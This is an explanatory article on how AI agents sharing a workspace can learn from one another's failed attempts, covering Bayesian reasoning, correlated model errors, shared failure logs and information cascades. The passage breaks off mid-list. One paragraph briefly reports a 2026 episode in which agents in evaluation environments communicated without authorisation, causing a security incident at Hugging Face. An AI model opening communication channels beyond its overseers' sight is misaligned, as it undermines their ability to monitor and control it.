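# How AI agents should learn from other agents' visible mistakes in shared environments

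## What one agent can infer from another's failure

An AI agent is a program, now usually a language model with access to tools, that takes a series of actions toward a goal. It might open a file or run a command, then use the result to choose its next step. Companies and researchers increasingly run several agents in the same environment, where each can see some of what the others tried and how it went. People and many animals learn a great deal in that position. This is called social learning, which means changing one's behaviour based on what others did or what happened to them. For AI agents, the hard part is interpreting a failure, since the same failure can have several causes.

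Two coding agents share a repository, the folder that holds a software project's files and their history. One test keeps failing. The first agent suspects an outdated library, so it upgrades the library and runs the tests, but gets the same error. It undoes the change and leaves a line in the project log: "Upgraded the library, test still fails." The second agent then picks up the same bug. It would also have started by upgrading the library, and now has to decide whether to try that anyway.

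The two agents are *peers*, meaning each can see the other's actions, results or messages. The abandoned upgrade is a *visible failure*, an unsuccessful attempt that another agent can observe directly or through a record. The log is a *shared record*, as is any memory or workspace that several agents can read and at least some can write to. If the second agent repeats the upgrade and gets the same error for the same reason, it commits a *redundant error*, a mistake that a peer has already made and left evidence of. Redundant errors waste time and computing power, but skipping the upgrade could mean missing a fix that works, because the first agent may have botched it.

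### Four explanations of the same log line

Suppose an agent reports that it upgraded a library to fix a failing test, but the test still fails. The bug may have nothing to do with the library, in which case other agents should drop that approach. The approach may be right but badly executed, for example if the agent upgraded a copy of the library that the tests never load, and then it makes sense to repeat the upgrade more carefully. If the attempt failed because a server the test depends on was down for ten minutes, it makes sense to try again later. The report may also be false, because the agent misread the output or never ran the tests. In an environment with hostile agents, someone may have planted the failure to keep others away from an option that works. If the report may be false, other agents should check it before doing anything else.

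*Do dogs rationally infer the causes of failed actions?* (Bastos, Foster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who keeps failing to push a door open. The person may be too weak, the door may need pulling, or it may be locked. An observer cannot tell which from one failure, but often can from a pattern of failures, and even infants use such patterns. In *16-month-olds rationally infer causes of failed actions*, Gweon and Schulz showed infants a toy that, in every condition, played music on two presses of a button and stayed silent on two others. In one condition, one adult had both successes and another had both failures. In the other two, the failures did not depend on the person, because either a single adult had two successes and two failures or two adults had one of each. The infant then got the toy and could not make it play. When the failures had depended on the person,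 68.4% of infants first tried changing the person, by handing the toy to a parent. Only about 30% did so in the other conditions, where the rest went for a different toy.

An agent that can watch another fail won't necessarily infer anything from the failure. In a study by Bastos and colleagues, dogs watched people succeed or fail at opening two gates, but preferred neither the competent person nor the working gate.

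The coding agents' log needs to record who tried the upgrade, on which version, and what else was going on, so that a reader can compare cases as the infants did. If three unrelated peers all fail with the upgrade, the problem is probably the upgrade, but if one of them fails with everything, the problem is probably that peer. A bare list of failures wouldn't let the reader tell these cases apart. The reader can also check for itself. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, put teams of three agents on one repository with a common message board, and found that agents typically re-checked a peer's claim before acting on it. Re-checking guards against false reports, but it uses up some of the time that sharing saves.

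### Action, outcome and reason

An observer may see only what a peer did, or also how it turned out, or also why. Suppose the second agent finds the upgrade in the project history with no test result beside it. It learns only that a peer thought the upgrade worth trying, which is mild evidence in the upgrade's favour. A recorded failure can turn the same entry into evidence against the upgrade.

Burke, Tobler and colleagues (2010), in *Neural mechanisms of observational learning*, tested how seeing another player's choices and results affects people's own choices. Their 21 participants repeatedly chose between two abstract images, one of which gave a good result 80% of the time and the other 20%. Before choosing, participants saw nothing of another player, only that player's choice, or both the choice and its result. They picked the better image more often when they saw the choice, and more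 often still when they also saw the result. They copied the other player on 66.4% of trials when they saw only the choice, but on 41.1% when they also saw the result. So observers who see only choices copy more and do worse than those who also see results, at least in a small laboratory game where the results are unambiguous.

In that game, chance alone decided whether a given choice succeeded, so there was no reason to report. Software failures usually have causes, and the reported reason can matter more than the outcome. "Upgraded, same timeout as before" and "upgrade aborted, package server refused the connection" both record a failure. The first entry makes the library an unlikely cause of the problem, while the second leaves it about as likely as before. The outcome shows that something needs explaining, and the reason helps a reader judge which of the four explanations is more likely.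 However, the reason is the peer's own diagnosis, and an agent that made a mistake in the attempt may also have misdiagnosed the failure.

### One failure, two failures, and two copies of one failure

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, gives the size of the shift. Suppose that before reading the log, the second agent thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the upgrade is a working route. Assume also that a working route still fails 30% of the time, through slips in execution or bad conditions, while a broken route always fails.

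The agent could be looking at a failure for one of two reasons:

- the route works and the attempt failed anyway: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- the route is broken: 0.4 × 1 = 0.40

After one failure, the probability that the route works is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40), or 0.31. If a second peer, whose slips are independent of the first's, also fails, the probability that the route works and both peers fail is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054. The probability that the route is broken and both fail is still 0.40, so the probability that the route works falls to 0.054 / 0.454, or 0.12. A single success at any point would prove that the route works, because a broken route never succeeds.

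Whether 0.31 is low enough to give up depends on how long another attempt would take compared with the alternatives. The second agent's chance of success with the upgrade was 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 before it read the log and is 0.31 × 0.7 = 0.22 afterwards. If an upgrade takes a minute and the next idea on the list takes an hour, trying again is still reasonable. The calculation also assumes that the log accurately records what happened. If the same line would have appeared whatever had happened, the estimate stays at 0.6.

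The calculation also assumes that the two peers fail independently. If the second peer instead shares all of the first one's errors, a working route that fails for one will also fail for the other. The second failure was then certain once the first had happened, whether or not the route works, so it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.31. An agent that counts the two log entries as separate evidence will abandon the route too confidently.

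If the agent shares all of its peer's errors, as assumed above, the upgrade has no chance of working for it, even though the chance that the upgrade works for somebody is still 0.31. The agent should therefore not attempt the upgrade, but it should not rule it out for others, because an agent of a different kind might well succeed.

### How often models err together

Real agents fall between those extremes. *Correlated errors* are errors that agents tend to make together, for instance because they run on the same model, learned from overlapping data or misread the same ambiguous instruction. The usual measure is a correlation coefficient, which is 0 when an error by one agent makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely, and 1 when the two always err together.

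Recent measurements have found high correlations between models' errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied language models as judges that pick the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The paper calculates an effective number of independent judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula, the three leading models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten verdicts from smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, had an average correlation of 0.21 and are equivalent to about 3.5. When a leading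 model was paired with a small one, their errors correlated at only 0.07.

These numbers can be used in the worked example. If two agents' failures on a working route have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail on it is 0.09 + 0.21ρ, and the remaining steps of the calculation are the same.

| Correlation of the two agents' failures | Probability that the route works after both fail | Second agent's chance of success after seeing the first fail |
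|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 1 (all errors shared) | 0.31 | 0 |

The correlations in the middle rows come from judging answers, not from fixing code, so they give only a sense of scale. Part of any such correlation could also arise because some questions are hard for every model, which in the example corresponds to a broken route rather than to shared slips. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the smaller models' errors, the correlation among leading models on their main test set barely changed.

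Other tasks give similar or higher figures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models included GPT-4o and are now old. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. At that level, thirty answers from different models are worth fewer than two independent ones. Thirty answers from one model are worth little more than one, because they scatter independently around a typical value that is itself wrong, and repetition does not correct it.

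When models miss the same question, they also tend to give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a multiple-choice leaderboard where every question has three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure is 87%. If two peers agree that a route leads nowhere, they may therefore share the same tempting misconception.

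Switching to another company's model only partly avoids shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but more accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. Hossain and colleagues found hardly any difference between models from the same company (0.40) and models from different companies (0.42). The low figure for pairs of a leading and a small model suggests that models of different capability share fewer errors than models from different companies do, though this rests on a handful of models and the weaker model is wrong more often.

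Pairwise correlations can also underestimate how often every agent fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The uncertainty is wide, with only 17 such problems. All 17 have known answers, but a reader of a shared record would find 67 failures and no success for each one and would very likely conclude that it cannot be solved.

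The evidence closest to the two agents in the repository is in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave coding agents the specification of a missile-launch decision program from a well-known 1986 experiment with human programmers. They varied the agent software, the underlying model and the programming language, and ran each of the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Twenty-seven programs never failed. Among the other 21, more than half of all pairs failed on exactly the same inputs: 34 of 52 pairs written with the same agent software, and 87 of 158 pairs written with different software.

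Many of these failures had the same source. One condition in the specification is whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so checking it requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. A log entry that gave the reason, "used the circle through the points instead of the smallest circle around them", might have kept the next agent from repeating the mistake, while "program failed" would not have. Recording the reason is therefore most useful for shared errors, because a peer with the same blind spot cannot be relied on to find the error unaided.

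A second attempt can still be useful. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority output, average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131.

### Traces without messages

In the cases so far, the first agent left a deliberate note, but agents can also pick up information that nobody meant to pass on. Biologists call coordination through traces left in a shared medium *stigmergy*, a term they first used for termites building nests. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested whether language-model agents coordinate in a similar way when nobody has told them that other agents exist.

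Each run had four agents with short arithmetic tasks. They shared a small store where they could list, write and read named entries, but the instructions described it as a convenience for the agent's own work. Two of the agents each had to report the product of two quantities, C_A and C_B. One had the number needed to compute C_A and the other had the number needed to compute C_B, so neither could report the product without a value that the other had computed. The main measure was whether any agent read an entry that another agent had written.

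The nine models differed widely in how often such a reading occurred. It occurred in 50 of 50 runs with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4, 40 of 40 with Claude Haiku 4.5, 45 of 49 with GPT-5 nano, and 26 of 49 with GPT-5.4 mini. It was rare with Gemini 3.8 Flash (6 of 96) and Claude Sonnet 5 (2 of 50), and never occurred with Gemini 3.7 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A second researcher rebuilt the set-up from a written protocol and found broadly the same pattern, although one model's rate was much lower and another's could not be estimated.

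Two further comparisons show what drove the result. In the first, each agent got a private store with identical instructions, and the number of runs in which both GPT-6 Astra partners reported the right product fell from 49 of 50 to none, and from 47 to none in the rebuilt version. The second removed the clause "check your workspace again before submitting" from the instructions. In both versions, GPT-6 Astra agents then read another agent's entry in 1 of 50 runs instead of all 50. They still looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, but didn't check it again after their partner had written. The models with low rates mostly wrote nothing for a partner to find. When a listing did show an agent someone else's entry, the agent went on to read it in 493 of 501 runs.

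The agents were probably keeping notes for themselves rather than trying to communicate, since GPT-6 Astra agents wrote their partial results just as often when the store was private. The entries in these experiments were useful intermediate values, not failures, so the results do not show how an agent would treat a peer's failed attempt. But agents can read an error log in a shared scratch folder as easily as any other entry, and a designer who believes that two agents work independently may be wrong if they share a cache.

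One run shows how such a trace can mislead. Two agents with self-contained tasks each had to find the eighth term of a different number sequence, and both saved their answer under the name "eighth_term". The first agent wrote 52, and the second overwrote it with 77, the correct answer for its own sequence. When the first agent read back 77, it noted that "the cached 77 is incorrect" and correctly submitted 52. The entry lacked *provenance* (a record of who produced it, when and from what evidence) and *scope* (the conditions under which it holds). A recorded failure that lacks them can cause the same confusion.

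Unplanned channels also exist outside such experiments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 episode in which agents in the company's evaluation environments communicated without authorisation. The episode led to a security incident at the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Four positions

Designers disagree about how one agent should use a log of another's failures. Some want every agent to record its failures where all the others can read them, so that they don't repeat the same mistakes. Others want agents to finish their own attempts before they see anyone else's, because separate attempts provide more evidence and because agents that watch one another can fall into an information cascade, where each newcomer follows earlier choices whatever its own evidence suggests. A third group would let each agent decide when to consult its peers and which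 of them to learn from. A fourth would have agents check a reported failure before relying on it, since the report may be mistaken or planted.

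## The case for a shared record of failures

Supporters of a shared record argue that a group of agents should explore each dead end only once. Suppose eight agents work on a project one after another, and each has an even chance of trying a tempting but useless approach that takes an hour to rule out. If they don't share their results, the group loses four hours on average. If the first agent to fail leaves a note that the others believe, the group loses about one hour, plus the few minutes it takes to write and read the note. The saving grows with the number of agents.

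Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, argues that agents are better placed than people to keep a record of failures. Scientists get little credit for failed work, so what they learn from it survives mostly as informal knowledge inside laboratories. Agents don't need credit, and a designer can assign one to do nothing but write up failures. Wang would like these records to become a shared resource for science, alongside positive findings.

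### How much work agents repeat

*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) describes the problem on a large computing cluster shared by many users, where 88,588 jobs used identical scripts and more than two million ran the same application. Many failures there come from the shared system rather than anything specific to one user, so a fix that one user's agent finds would often help other users' agents. But accounts don't share a record of failures, so the group deals with each pitfall "once per user rather than once per cluster". The job counts measure how much the users' work overlaps, not how many failures agents repeated.

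*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes a project in which an Anthropic researcher had 16 agents write a compiler. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file to a common folder, which worked well as long as there were many separate failing tests to share out. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 of them did not help.

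A log of failures would not have prevented this, because each agent succeeded in fixing the bug. Carlini solved the problem with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel broke, the fault lay in that selection. This let each agent track down a different bug in different files. Failure records played a smaller part in the project. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a running document of failed approaches. Later sessions, which started with no memory of earlier ones, could read it.

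Agents can duplicate work even when they share notes. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), four agents that could read one another's attempts and notes worked on libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features, and the second copies added nothing to the best score. The two agents began the first feature at about the same time, before either attempt was visible. One agent had announced its plan to build the second feature, but its peer would have had to reread the right note to find out.

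A record of failures can therefore save work only for agents that have not yet started on an approach that failed. Agents also need to see what their peers are about to try, so that they don't work on the same thing at once.

### What a record of successes leaves out

A group could also record only what worked. Wang observes that automated research systems mostly do this, using a failure to debug the current attempt and then keeping no record of it.

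*Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) showed how such a record misleads companies that try to learn from one another. Observers see mainly the companies that survived, so their sample contains too few failures. Risky practices can then appear to improve performance even if they make no difference on average. Suppose that half of all risky companies earn 10 and the other half earn nothing, while every cautious company earns 5, so both groups average 5. If the companies that earn nothing close down, an observer sees risky companies earning 10 and cautious ones earning 5, and concludes that taking risks increases earnings.

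Denrell got the idea at a seminar about people who had founded several companies, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Krakovsky, 2004). The speaker described these founders as unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought someone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, since a bad project loses the most money when its founder persists and persuades others to invest.

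A project log can mislead agents in the same way if it keeps only successes. Suppose upgrading a library fixed a bug in four of 20 attempts, while clearing a cache fixed it in all four attempts. The log would show four successes for each method, so they would look equally good. Evidence about failed companies tends to disappear with them, but software can log every attempt an agent makes. If an agent's memory lacks failures, it is usually because a designer chose to leave them out.

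Recording failures does not remove every bias. Denrell also warned that people call a decision visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly, even if the behaviour was the same. An agent that writes up a failure already knows the outcome, so it may blame a sound approach for a failure caused by bad luck.

### A common log in practice

Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, built a common log into DeLM, a framework that runs on top of existing coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Two or four agents work on the same task without a manager. Each has its own copy of the files and hands in its own complete solution. They coordinate through a task queue and a log, the "shared context", in the following way:

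1. The first agent reads the task, reserves one part for itself and puts complementary parts in the queue for its peers. After that, any agent can add items.
2. Agents claim items from the queue. The first claim wins, no agent can hold more than one unfinished claim, and everyone can see who is working on what.
3. As they work, agents post short entries to the log. A FACT entry records a finding that observations support, and a FAIL entry records an approach or hypothesis that observations contradicted. Both have separate fields for scope and evidence. A third type of entry summarises a finished item, and any entry can have files attached.
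4. Before starting a new line of diagnosis, an agent reads whatever is new in the log. If a peer has already answered the question, the agent should choose another one, unless conditions have changed or there is contradictory evidence.
5. Nobody can edit an entry. An agent that finds a defect in a peer's result adds a FAIL entry stating when the defect occurs, and the correction follows as another new entry or as a repair task.
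6. Before handing in its solution, each agent reads the log again and deals with any open failure that affects it.

The scope and evidence fields hold the information that was missing from "Upgraded the library, test still fails". The exception in step 4 covers cases such as a server that was down during the first attempt and has since come back.

Mao and colleagues give an example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. One of its functions left out the comma that Python requires in a tuple, or list of values, with a single element. One agent changed the code that prints Python expressions, which was the obvious place to look, and recorded that the output stayed the same. A second agent read the entry, looked elsewhere and found a separate piece of code that assembled tuples by hand. The first agent had labelled its negative result a FACT, so an entry's label does not reliably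 show whether it reports a failure.

Another example shows how a manager can mishandle a finding. The task involved the search function in Django, a framework for building websites, where a tempting simplification breaks some searches. In AOrchestra, a system with a main agent in charge, a sub-agent found this problem, but the main agent treated it as a trade-off and the run failed. With DeLM, an agent logged the unsafe case along with a test for when the simplification is safe, and a peer then applied the simplification only where it was safe. Mao and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate how the log can help, so they don't show how often it does.

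The main results come from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark in which agents solve problems at the command line. Mao and colleagues used ten tasks that had taken Codex between 15 minutes and an hour, and ran each set-up three times. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Model and set-up | Accuracy | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one agent (Codex) | 71.67% ± 11.55 | 26.9 | $9.01 |
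| GPT-6 Astra, DeLM with two agents | 85.00% ± 13.23 | 17.5 | $13.65 |
| GPT-6 Astra, DeLM with four agents | 81.67% ± 12.33 | 13.2 | $23.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one agent (Claude Code) | 81.67% ± 2.89 | 130.8 | $20.31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, DeLM with two agents | 93.33% ± 3.33 | 64.8 | $17.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, DeLM with four agents | 89.17% ± 5.20 | 52.5 | $29.98 |

With two agents instead of one, accuracy rose by 13.3 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11.7 points for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra's scores varied between runs by about as much as its gain, so the Claude Opus 5.5 result is more reliable. On ten long tasks from DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the gains were 10 points for GPT-6 Astra and 16.7 for Claude Opus 5.5. Task length matters because a single agent often finishes short tasks before coordination can help.

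Going from two agents to four lowered accuracy on Terminal-Bench by 3 to 4 points, a small drop compared with the variation between runs. Mao and colleagues attribute the drop to agents building less of their solutions themselves and taking more from their peers, so a defect in one shared component can end up in several solutions. On DeepSWE, accuracy fell by 8.3 points with GPT-6 Astra but rose by 2.5 with Claude Opus 5.5. Still, a shared log can spread an agent's mistakes as well as help other agents avoid them.

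These gains cannot be credited specifically to sharing failures, because no experiment removed only the FAIL entries from the DeLM log. The log also carries working code, partial results and claims, and much of the time it saves is time that agents would otherwise spend waiting. On one task, four DeLM agents spent 2% of their time waiting, compared with 44% when Claude Code's main agent delegated to sub-agents. Mao and colleagues ran three experiments, each removing one part of the system: early sharing of partial results, information about what peers were doing, or the whole log, which they replaced with direct messages. Each change slowed two agents to roughly the speed of one, and hiding what peers were doing slowed them most.

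Accuracy changed much less. With GPT-6 Astra, replacing the entire log with direct messages lowered it by 3.0 points, less than a quarter of the 13.3-point gain. This suggests that most of the accuracy gain does not depend on keeping a permanent record. It does not show that knowing about failures was unimportant, because agents could still warn one another about them by message.

The rules for admitting entries also changed during 2026. In the June version, Mao and Mirhoseini (2026) described a "shared verified context" to which agents wrote verified updates. In the October version, an agent may post a result as soon as a peer could use it, without running new checks. Each agent checks its own final solution against the original task, but may rely on a peer's evidence without repeating the test. Peers get information sooner this way, but a mistaken FAIL entry can turn them away from a good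 approach before anyone has checked the entry. The two versions differ in other ways, so comparing their results would not settle which rule works better.

### A separate agent to write up failures

Wang's experiments come closer to testing failure records on their own. When an attempt fails, a separate *curator* agent writes a record of it to a bank that research agents can read. The curator works from the attempt's code, output and notes. Wang expects the curator to be less likely to present a failure as a near miss because it did not make the attempt itself.

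Each record covers what the agent tried, what happened, why it failed and what to try instead. The curator also has to classify the failure using a fixed list of terms:

- **Layer:** whether the problem lay in the implementation, the communication between agents or the method itself
- **Scope:** whether the failure is local, holds only under certain conditions or is general
- **Degree:** how strong the evidence is, with options such as contradicted, partial and inconclusive
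- **Action:** whether to retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the route
- **Risk:** how much harm would follow from ignoring the record, from a minor omission to false progress

In the library example, a botched upgrade would be an implementation failure that calls for a retry, but if the bug had nothing to do with the library, upgrading would be the wrong method. The curator has to choose between such explanations because the terms are fixed, though it can still choose the wrong one.

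Before its next experiment, a research agent must mark each record as adopted or rejected and give a reason that refers to the specific failure. The agent can therefore reject a warning but cannot overlook it. A person can later read the reasons and judge whether they made sense.

Wang first tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 38 ScienceAgentBench tasks whose results a program can check. ScienceAgentBench is a set of data-analysis tasks from published research. The table gives the number of tasks each percentage represents and, where Wang reports it, the median number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) for the whole procedure.

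| Set-up | Tasks solved | Total tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 12 (31.6%) | not reported |
| Fresh retry with no memory | 12 (31.6%) | not reported |
| Retry with one failure record | 14 (36.8%) | 53,000 |
| Three rounds with raw code and error output | 17 (44.7%) | 56,000 |
| Retry with one record distilled from three failed rounds | 18 (47.4%) | 101,000 |

Agents retrying with one failure record solved two more tasks than agents retrying without it, and the record distilled from three rounds led to one more solved task than raw feedback did. The second comparison is also uneven, because the agent with the distilled record got a fourth attempt and the procedure used almost twice as many tokens. Wang points out that writing a record is easier to justify when several agents read it. Each record in this experiment served only one retry, so the experiment did not measure the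 saving that supporters of shared records care about most.

A good record can help agents abandon an approach that keeps failing, as one of the tasks shows. An agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. It tried a neural network three times, changing the training settings after the first attempt and the network's size after the second, but every attempt ran out of time on an ordinary processor. The curator treated all three as the same failed approach because the computation was too heavy for the processor each time. It recommended linear regression, a much simpler method, and the next agent passed. The raw output of the three timeouts contained the same evidence, but the earlier agent had responded to it by adjusting the network.

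Wang's second test used two recent equations that describe how a current and a wave affect each other. They have no standard method of solution. Agents first ran stress tests on these equations and simpler related ones, and filled a bank with 43 negative and 15 positive records. Other agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then tried three new simulation problems, with up to three rounds for each. They solved none without the bank, one with only its positive records, and all three with only its negative records or with the full bank.

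The result for positive records fits Denrell's argument. On one problem, an agent with only positive records borrowed a method that had worked on a simpler equation, but the method failed on the coupled pair. With a record of where the method fails, the agent could have known this before trying it.

However, the negative records also contained successes. One record, a warning against a damping setting that was far too weak, included a value that had worked on the same kind of starting conditions as one of the test problems. An agent with only negative records used this value and solved the problem. Wang acknowledges that without it the agent would have known what to avoid but not which value to use. The experiment therefore supports detailed accounts of failure that include what to do instead more than it supports bare warnings. It also covers only three problems, and on a different pair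 of equations the bank misled an agent on one of four tasks.

### Advice that hardens with repetition

*SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which up to eight agents at a time search the web to fill in tables of facts. The system's "failure memory" stores unproductive searches, inaccessible sources, rejected claims and similar dead ends. Each record holds the type of failure, a signature that identifies it within the task, advice on what to do instead, how many times it has happened and when it last happened. When a new failure matches an existing record, the system raises the count and strengthens the "do not retry" advice.

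A shared record of failures makes sense when the environment causes them. In one run, agents were looking for articles on migration when the publisher Wiley and the online library JSTOR repeatedly refused them access. The agents switched to open databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex and finished with 57 articles and 96.3% of the table filled in. Another agent would probably have met the same refusals, so the repeated failures were a good reason to look elsewhere.

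The count is less informative when the agents themselves cause the failure. SearchOS runs all its searching agents on the same model, GLM-5, so they may all word a query badly in the same way. A simple way to model correlated errors is to assume that all agents share the same outcome with probability ρ, and otherwise succeed or fail independently. The correlation between any two agents' failures on a working route is then ρ, and the chance that *n* agents all fail on it is 0.3ρ + (1 − ρ) × 0.3ⁿ. The table uses this assumption to extend the earlier library calculation to more failures, with the same starting figures, and gives the probability that the route works after each number of failures.

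| Failures recorded | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

If errors are independent, five failures make it almost certain that the route is broken. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among leading models acting as judges. With that correlation, there is still a one in five chance that the route works after five failures, and further failures hardly change this.

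With a correlation of 0.56, a sixth agent of the same kind has about a one in a thousand chance of succeeding after five failures, while an agent whose errors are independent of theirs has about a one in seven chance. "Do not retry" is good advice for the first agent but possibly bad advice for the second. Telling the two cases apart requires recording which model made each attempt, and the SearchOS records have no field for this.

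Strong advice can also outlast the conditions that justified it, because if every agent follows it, none makes the attempt that would show it is out of date. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of agents chose between options, including one that had failed and then recovered but was still listed at zero in their shared report. With the basic instructions, no agent tried that option again. Some did when the instructions described how an option might recover, though how many depended heavily on the report's layout. SearchOS stores the time of the latest failure, which could be used to weaken old warnings, but Zhang and colleagues describe no rule for lowering the count.

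On WideSearch, a benchmark for collecting large tables of facts, SearchOS scored 80.3 on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness, compared with 76.0 for the strongest competing system. These scores are the best of three runs. The failure memory is one of many parts of SearchOS that could have contributed, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it separately.

### Which failures to keep

A log that holds every failed step can bury the useful ones. In *Learning to Share*, Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) studied which results to add to a shared memory. Three teams of agents worked on the same question in parallel. After each step, a filter determined whether the result went into the memory. Every team could see a short summary of each stored result and open the full text if needed.

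Fioresi and colleagues trained a small language model by trial and error to act as the filter. They rewarded it when the teams reached a correct answer, gave it a bonus for admitting an entry that a team later opened in a successful run, and penalized it for admitting too much. The table compares this filter with other policies on two benchmarks for AI assistants, with GPT-5.1 as the agents' model.

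| What entered the shared memory | AssistantBench accuracy and time | GAIA accuracy and time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0%, 1,389 seconds | 47.9%, 1,005 seconds |
| Every step | 23.0%, 784 seconds | 44.2%, 967 seconds |
| Steps chosen by an untrained language model | 25.7%, 856 seconds | 45.8%, 853 seconds |
| Steps chosen by the trained filter | 26.7%, 882 seconds | 49.1%, 792 seconds |

Sharing every step saved time but lowered accuracy on both benchmarks. On GAIA, which has 165 tasks, it led to about six fewer correct answers than no sharing. The trained filter gave the best accuracy, but on GAIA it led to only about two more correct answers than no sharing, so the clearest benefit is speed. On AssistantBench the filter admitted 85% of steps, so leaving out about one step in seven was enough to turn a small loss in accuracy into a gain.

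Some of the steps the filter left out were failures. In one case, a team learned from the shared memory that a file of World Bank data had already been downloaded, and wrote code to read it. The code crashed because it was written for three columns and the file had 70. The filter discarded this step, and Fioresi and colleagues consider that correct, since the step produced nothing that others could reuse. A supporter of failure records would disagree. The file was available to every team, so another team could easily have made the same mistake, which one line about the file's layout would have prevented.

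The training may also have taught the filter to undervalue warnings, because the filter earned the bonus only for entries that a team opened in full. If the summary mentions that an attempt to read the file ended in an error, a team can avoid the mistake without opening the entry, and the filter gets no bonus for admitting that entry.

*MetaShare* (2026) reports a test of whether agents benefit from the content of failure records or just from having more to read. Groups of agents that improve themselves by trying out changes shared records of each change and whether it helped or hurt, with a separate category for changes to avoid. In the comparison condition, the records were equally long, but the failures were shuffled so that they no longer matched the changes that had caused them. *MetaShare* attributes the gain to the correct match between changes and outcomes, not to the extra text.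 Across five areas, including coding, grading mathematics and designing rewards for robots, agents with accurate records improved faster than a baseline without them and ended up at least as good.

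## The case for keeping agents' attempts independent

Supporters of independence value a group of agents mainly as a way to gather evidence. Eight agents that try to fix a bug separately produce eight pieces of evidence about what works. If each agent reads the earlier results before it starts, the later attempts depend partly on the earlier ones, and the eight results may provide little more information than two or three independent ones.

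The worry comes from two 1992 economics papers, which showed that a group can settle on the wrong choice even when every member reasons perfectly and the members together know enough to choose correctly.

### How a cascade starts

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first person's hint favoured A. The two hints cancel out, so the second person relies on the 51% chance and also goes to A. The second person would have chosen A with either hint, so the third person learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision. All 100 people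 end up at A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models how often this goes wrong. To apply the model to coding agents, suppose a proposed fix has a 50% chance of working. Each agent runs its own diagnostic, which is right 70% of the time, and the diagnostics err independently. The agents decide in turn whether to pursue or reject the fix. Each sees the earlier decisions but not the earlier diagnostic results, and tosses a coin if its evidence is evenly balanced.

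Suppose the first agent's diagnostic is negative:

1. The first agent has nothing else to go on, so it rejects the fix.
2. The second agent infers that the first diagnostic was negative. If its own is negative too, it rejects. If its own is positive, the two cancel and it tosses a coin, so it may reject the fix despite a positive diagnostic.
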